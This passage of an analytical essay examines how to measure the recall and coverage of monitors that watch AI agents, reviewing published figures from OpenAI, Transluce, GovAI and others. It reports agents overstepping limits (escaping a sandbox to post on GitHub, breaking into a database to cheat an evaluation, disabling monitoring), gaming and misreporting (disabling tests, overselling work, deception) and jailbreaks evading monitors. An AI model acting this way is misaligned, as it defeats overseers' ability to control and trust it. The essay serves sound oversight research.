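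The same card describes a separate monitor for dangerous biological and cybersecurity requests, which was tested on a mix of production traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. The investigators' conversations are especially useful if the investigators found them without the monitor's help. But a single recall figure for the whole set would be an average weighted by how many examples OpenAI took from each source. Across the card's monitoring tests, recall ranges from near zero to 100%.

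### Measures that do not change with the base rate

Test builders also choose how many negatives to include, which sets the test's base rate. Half the responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are positives, so Gemini-2.5-Flash's recall of 85% and false-alarm rate of 36% give it a precision of 70% on the benchmark. At a base rate of 1%, the same two rates would give a precision of 2.3%.

F1, a common summary score, has the same weakness. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2pr/(p + r), which equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of positives. As shares of all items, correct flags are rπ, flags are rπ + f(1 − π), and positives are π, so

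F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

The base rate π doesn't cancel, so Guan and colleagues prefer r(1 − f), which is recall multiplied by the share of negatives that the monitor doesn't flag. The table compares the measures for a monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | r(1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
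| 1% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.17 | 0.98 |

This matters most when researchers compare AI models that misbehave at different rates. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about the choice of metric, describes five hypothetical models whose misbehaviour is equally easy to detect. The model that misbehaves least would have the lowest F1, so it would look the hardest to monitor. (The post gives an F1 of 0.33 for a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, but its own formula gives 0.66.) F1 can also be high for a useless monitor. If 90% of items are positives, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95, while its r(1 − f) is zero.

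Recall is independent of the base rate only if the mix of positives stays the same, and changes that make a model misbehave less often may alter that mix. The earlier monitor catches 95% of crude misbehaviour and 20% of careful misbehaviour, so its recall is 80% when 80 of every 100 cases are crude. If better training eliminates 72 of the crude cases and none of the careful ones, recall falls to 41%, even though the number of missed cases also falls, but only from 20 to about 16. The drop in recall is real, but it comes from the change in the model's behaviour, since the monitor is the same.

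### Reviewers' workload

The main objection to setting precision aside is that people have to read the alerts. At precision p, reviewers read an average of 1/p alerts for each real case they find, so a monitor with good recall and a seemingly low false-alarm rate can still overwhelm them.

Multiplying recall by the true-negative rate can hide a large difference in false alarms. *CoT monitorability* points out that a monitor with 64% recall and no false alarms gets the same score as one with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 items with 1,000 positives, the first monitor finds 640 positives and raises 640 alerts. The second finds 800 but raises 20,600 alerts, so its precision is under 4%. An operator who needs to catch as many positives as possible might still prefer the second monitor, but the score can't be used to choose between them.

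The product also barely changes across small false-alarm rates, although differences in that range matter most in practice. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 99% and the base rate is 0.1%. Raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% lowers the product only from 0.989 to 0.980, but precision falls from 50% to 9% and alerts per 100,000 items rise from about 200 to about 1,100.

Changes that improve recall often raise the false-alarm rate too. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, Gemini-2.5-Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would read 63 alerts for each real case they found, instead of 43. However, the same change improved both rates for Qwen3-14B.

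It therefore makes sense to report a test set's recall and false-alarm rate separately, with the number and source of the cases behind each. An operator can then calculate precision for the expected base rate, as Brabec and colleagues recommend, and decide how many alerts reviewers can handle. OpenAI faces this choice in setting its severity threshold. In its test, reviewing everything rated 2 or above would catch nearly all the borderline cases, while a threshold of 3 would catch 69%. But when OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor rated only 34 at severity 3 or above and about 7,400 at severity 1 or 2.

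## Reading published claims about monitoring AI systems

### OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI published a flag rate, a precision and a recall for one of its monitors. The identity rπ = pq gives the base rate from these three figures. But the flag rate came from real traffic and the precision and recall came from a test set, so the result depends on which test-set measurements also hold for real traffic.

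OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for signs that the answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI ran it on a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use, and it flagged about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking and about 4.8% from its predecessor, o3. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%.

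If both of those rates held on real traffic, 2.0% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive (0.81 × 2.1% / 0.84), and 4.6% of o3's were. In 100,000 responses from gpt-5-thinking, the monitor would have caught about 1,700 deceptive ones and missed about 325. These estimates are close to the flag rates only because precision and recall are nearly equal.

Precision changes with the base rate, however, so it is more reasonable to carry over recall and the false-alarm rate. OpenAI didn't publish the false-alarm rate, but it follows from the share of the dataset that was deceptive. Call that share d. Bayes' theorem in odds form gives

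0.81 / 0.19 = (0.84 / f) × d / (1 − d)

f = 0.197 × d / (1 − d)

If half the dataset was deceptive, the monitor's false positive rate, f, was 19.7%. A monitor that flags 19.7% of honest responses and 84% of deceptive ones must flag at least 19.7% of any traffic, but this one flagged 2.1%. For the figures to be consistent, f can't be above 2.1%, so d, the deceptive share of the dataset, can't be above 9.6%. OpenAI doesn't state d. The table uses the Rogan-Gladen formula to calculate the deception rate in the traffic for three possible values of d.

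| Deceptive share of the dataset, d | False-alarm rate, f | Deception rate, gpt-5-thinking | Precision on its traffic | Deception rate, o3 | Precision on its traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% | 5.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 51% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 19% | 3.8% | 66% |

At d = 5%, half of the alerts on gpt-5-thinking would be false, although the published precision is 81%.

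Test sets usually contain a far higher share of positives than real traffic does, so d, the deceptive share of the dataset, may well have been above 9.6%. In that case the monitor behaved differently on the dataset and on real traffic. Perhaps the dataset's honest conversations were unusually hard to tell from deceptive ones, and f, the false positive rate, was much lower on real traffic. If we assume only that the 84% recall also holds on real traffic, and let f be anything up to the flag rate, the deception rate could be from 0 to 2.5% for gpt-5-thinking and from 0 to 5.7% for o3.

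Nobody has published a measurement of the monitor's recall on the traffic itself. If the 81% precision on that traffic is right and we assume nothing about recall, the recall for gpt-5-thinking could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. The 84% is an estimate for one mix of deception, and OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it is based on, so its margin of error is also unknown.

The fall in deception from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is better supported than the deception rate of either model. Flags fell by 56%. If recall and the false-alarm rate were the same for both models, deception fell by at least 56%, because subtracting the same false alarms from both flag rates makes the proportional drop larger. At d = 5%, the drop in deception is 72%.

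The comparison would fail if the monitor caught a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's deception than of o3's. With equal precision, a recall of 37% for gpt-5-thinking and 84% for o3 would mean that the two models were equally deceptive. That seems unlikely. In tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, gpt-5-thinking's chain of thought was on average easier to monitor than o3's. Its deception rate was also lower on constructed tasks, such as impossible coding tasks, where it was 17%, compared with 47% for o3.

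A single deception rate also mixes minor and serious cases. gpt-5-thinking did worse in only one category, leaving out citations that its instructions required, and in many of those cases it had no relevant sources to cite.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures for a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews the work of coding agents inside the company. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories, the full records of an agent's work in a session. It reviewed each trajectory within 30 minutes of its end. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered one at the highest level, which includes behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor also flagged every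 case that employees had reported separately.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI developers are delegating research to AI agents, puts the monitor's flag rate at between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories. These figures don't include the share of alerts that were correct or any count of misbehaviour among the trajectories that the monitor did not flag.

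Suppose there were 10 million sessions and all 1,000 alerts were correct. Recall could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 100%. At 90% recall, the monitor would have missed about 111 cases, or one in 90,000 unflagged sessions. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would require a random sample of about 270,000 unflagged sessions with no misbehaviour in any of them. At ten minutes per session, reviewing the sample would take 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. With 50 million sessions and the same number of alerts, the review would take five times as long.

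Many of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate red-teaming, in which staff tried to provoke or simulate misbehaviour. Those alerts shouldn't count towards recall on natural misbehaviour. If only 200 of the 1,000 alerts came from natural misbehaviour, 90% recall would allow 22 misses in 10 million sessions, and the sample would have to grow to about 1.3 million. The red-team cases could support a separate recall figure, since staff know how many they created, but a reader would need both that total and the number flagged.

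Zero alerts at the highest severity don't determine the monitor's recall at that level. Recall is undefined if no misbehaviour that severe occurred, and zero if any did, because the monitor never gave it the highest rating. Some of it might still have reached reviewers with a moderate rating.

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate, and therefore its recall, on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming. It also reported a perfect result on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but noted that the test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real deployments.

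### Employee reports as evidence

The match with employee reports is the only March figure that gives direct evidence about missed cases. If the reports were a random sample of misbehaviour, ten of them would support a lower bound of 74% on recall, while three would support a lower bound of only 37%. Readers therefore need to know how many reports there were.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, objects that the match reveals little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI's results give this some support. The monitor found additional incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice, so employees evidently miss some misbehaviour. The amount that both employees and the monitor miss is still unknown.

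When readers discussed the results online, one raised a similar objection, pointing out that employee reports are a low bar and asking how OpenAI tests the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack. OpenAI's models currently seem easy to monitor and unable to control what they write in their chain of thought, so in the near term a monitor should detect them considering or planning one. The researcher added that red-teaming the monitor, including by training models to obscure their reasoning, was a high priority.

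The argument that deliberate evasion is rare for now, or at least visible, is reasonable, but it depends on models continuing to reveal their plans. It also doesn't cover misbehaviour that involves no plan to evade anyone. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction may leave nothing suspicious in its reasoning. Nor can recall be calculated from this argument.

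The researcher also mentioned that OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, on every trajectory. If reviewers checked each monitor's flags, OpenAI could publish the monitors' relative recalls and an upper limit on each one's recall without labelling any unflagged sessions.

### Replays of earlier incidents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work autonomously for very long periods and sometimes circumvented its restrictions. For example, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox to post results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused access and built a new monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can interrupt it. Staff then tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which they knew the model had misbehaved.

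The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and staff judged all the missed ones low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts, so a reader can't calculate recall for the replayed cases. Even with counts, the result would apply only to kinds of misbehaviour that someone had already noticed. OpenAI also used observed failures to develop its new evaluations.

The claim that every miss was minor also depends on how staff graded severity. In one missed case, the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. Someone else might have graded these cases as more severe. The grades would be more convincing if reviewers had assigned them without knowing which actions the monitor had caught, as the lawyers in the STAIRS experiment did.

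OpenAI has since added more layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activations, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. It also lists three ways to evaluate the system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Readers can use a traffic audit to put a lower bound on recall if it includes a random sample of the activity that no layer flagged, and if they know the sample's size and what reviewers found in it.

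### Transluce's study of public coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research organisation Transluce tried to estimate how common misbehaviour is by using a language model to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from Transluce's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a dataset that researchers collected from open-source developers' public repositories.

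The judge looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for instance by disabling a test. In overselling, it makes its work sound more complete or better verified than it is. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
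| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These percentages are flag rates. The true rate is pq/r, where p is the judge's precision, q is the flag rate and r is the judge's recall, so the flag rate is too low when precision is higher than recall and too high when it is lower. The table shows true rates consistent with the 1.9% figure.

| Judge's precision | Judge's recall | True rate of severe evasion |
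|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 3.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 80% | 1.4% |

Zhang's team particularly wanted to avoid false positives among severe cases. They read cases the judge had called severe and revised its instructions when it was wrong. They then had a second model argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints the judge's full instructions, which require strong evidence in the transcript for a severe verdict and include the rule "unknown resolves to false". These steps should raise precision but lower recall, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

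The judge was also likely to miss some kinds of cases. It had more trouble with lies of omission, such as calling work ready to merge without having started a required review, because it had to check the entire transcript to recognise them. The transcripts also often didn't include enough of the code to show how much a skipped test mattered.

Some errors could instead inflate the count of evasions. For example, a few users seemed content for the agent to skip a review, although they never said so, and the judge may have counted those sessions as evasion. Without published precision and recall, we can make a well-founded guess about the direction of the bias, but we don't know its size.

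One user accounted for almost half of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break. The other users' cases made up only about 1% of the sessions. A confidence interval that treats the sessions as independent would be too narrow for a claim about coding agents in general.

Checking the judge's recall would require reviewing fairly few sessions, because severe evasion is common in this dataset. If all of its severe verdicts were correct, about 155 randomly chosen sessions with no severe evasion among them would support a recall of 50%, and about 1,400 would support 90%. The same check on OpenAI's internal monitor took 270,000 sessions in the earlier illustration.

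Transluce's rate is not a reliable estimate of the missing base rate for that monitor, because OpenAI's severity scale differs from Transluce's definition of "severe", and the agents, tasks and users differ too. If the rate did apply, 1.9% of 10 million sessions would be 190,000 cases of severe misbehaviour, and 1,000 correct alerts would be a recall of 0.5%. But rates can vary widely between sets of sessions. In Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the judge found at most one case of severe evasion, which is less than a fiftieth of the rate in the public data.

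### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of the monitoring from what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. It recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review
3. report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers then escalate
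4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that a misaligned model might carry out.

A synthetic attack is a transcript that testers construct to contain harmful actions. Multiplying three fractions gives an estimate of recall for the whole process: the share of outputs a company monitors, the share of attacks in those outputs that reach a reviewer, and the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. If these are 90%, 80% and 90%, the company catches about 65% of attacks, provided that attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity.

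Reporting the later stages would be a large improvement, because automated filters can discard a transcript that the monitor has flagged. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of those, so the filters pass about one in 2,000. If a monitor flagged 95% of attacks and the filters kept half of the flagged attacks, only 47.5% of attacks would reach a reviewer. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps.

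The number of transcripts people read limits how many cases of misbehaviour they can see, whatever the monitor's recall. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the 100,000 flags come from 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If one transcript in 100,000 contained serious misbehaviour, there would be 500 to 1,000 cases a week, and people who read 50 transcripts would see at most 5–10% of them. Reading one case might lead staff to others with the same cause.

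GovAI's fourth figure, the delay, matters if an attack counts as caught only when it is caught in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, reviewers would get through 1% of the flags in the first week and need nearly two years to clear them all.

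The five recommendations still wouldn't be enough to bound recall on real misbehaviour. Companies would also have to report the counts behind their fractions. Escalating 15 of 20 attacks and escalating 150 of 200 both give 75%, but the 95% lower bound on recall for attacks of that kind is 54% in the first case and 69% in the second. Companies would also have to break the results down by type of attack, since overall recall depends on the mix.

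The fifth recommendation is harder to follow. GovAI recognises that the second and third figures are informative only if synthetic attacks resemble real ones, but no company can measure the resemblance to attacks that nobody has observed. The GPT-5.5 tests showed that this resemblance can matter a lot, because the monitor gave lower ratings to misbehaviour missing from its instructions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites another example, from tests of Anthropic's monitors by the evaluation organisation METR. Basic jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards, reliably got past the monitors even when their instructions warned of the attack. A recall figure from transcripts without jailbreaks would not have revealed this weakness.

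GovAI's approach is nevertheless more practical for the most serious misbehaviour, where real cases may be so rare that no sample of feasible size would contain any. For milder misbehaviour, a random sample of unflagged activity would be better evidence because nobody has to guess what real cases look like, but the recommendations don't include one.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test that would combine the first three figures. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity and report the share that neither monitors nor people caught. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If a company planted 29 flaws at random and caught them all, it could claim 90% recall for flaws of that kind. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate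 real detection, since people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Coverage

A monitor can't flag activity that it never reads. Let u be the share of all positives that occur in monitored activity, r_m the recall there, and r_o the share of the other positives that someone catches by other means, such as a complaint. Then

r = u × r_m + (1 − u) × r_o

Since u can't be more than 1, overall recall is at most r_m + (1 − u) × r_o, which is the recall on monitored activity plus the share of all positives that people catch elsewhere. If people catch nothing elsewhere, overall recall can't exceed u, however good the monitor is.

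In 2026, OpenAI models broke into a production database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors didn't identify the incident because they weren't running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. However high their recall was on the traffic they monitored, they could not have caught this incident.

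Companies that publish coverage report the share of activity they monitor, while u is the share of positives. The two are equal only if misbehaviour is as common in unmonitored activity as in monitored activity. The table shows the highest possible overall recall when nobody catches any misbehaviour in unmonitored activity.

| Share of activity monitored | Misbehaviour equally common outside | 10 times as common outside | 100 times as common outside |
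|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |
| 94% | 94% | 61% | 14% |
| 75% | 75% | 23% | 3% |

Misbehaviour could well be more common in unmonitored activity, because agents sometimes create the gaps in monitoring themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to turn monitoring off.

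In March 2026 OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outside researchers spent three weeks at the company that summer, assessing how much agent activity the system monitored and whether agents could disable it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they estimated coverage at roughly 75% to 94% for the system as it stood on and before July 21.

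The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI's was for coding agents and the researchers looked at agent activity more generally. OpenAI was also expanding the system at the time. But a reader who applied the March figure to all of OpenAI's agents would have been far too optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's coverage claim similarly applies only to the company's most-used internal platform.

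Even a tiny gap in monitoring coverage can greatly lower the bound on recall. Suppose a company runs 10 million sessions and monitors 99.9% of them. Reviewers confirm 600 natural cases of misbehaviour among the alerts, then read 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find none. With 95% confidence, the monitor missed at most about 1,000 cases, so its recall on monitored activity is at least 37.5%. If nothing is known about the 10,000 unmonitored sessions, they could all contain misbehaviour, and the lower bound on overall recall falls to 5%. If the company could show that at most 1% of them did, the bound would rise to 35%.

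### What a claim needs to include

To calculate a useful lower bound on overall recall, a reader needs the following figures for the same period and the same definition of misbehaviour:

- the total number of sessions and the number that the monitor read
- the number of alerts, how many people reviewed, and how many they confirmed, with planted tests counted separately
- the size of a random sample of unflagged sessions and the number of positives in it, or a justified upper limit on the base rate
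- a limit on the number of positives in unmonitored activity, and the evidence for it
- how often reviewers overlook a positive or wrongly confirm a negative.

If a company uses known or planted cases instead of a random sample, it needs to publish how many there were, where they came from, and how many of them reviewers confirmed in the end. The resulting bound applies only to misbehaviour of the same kind as those cases.
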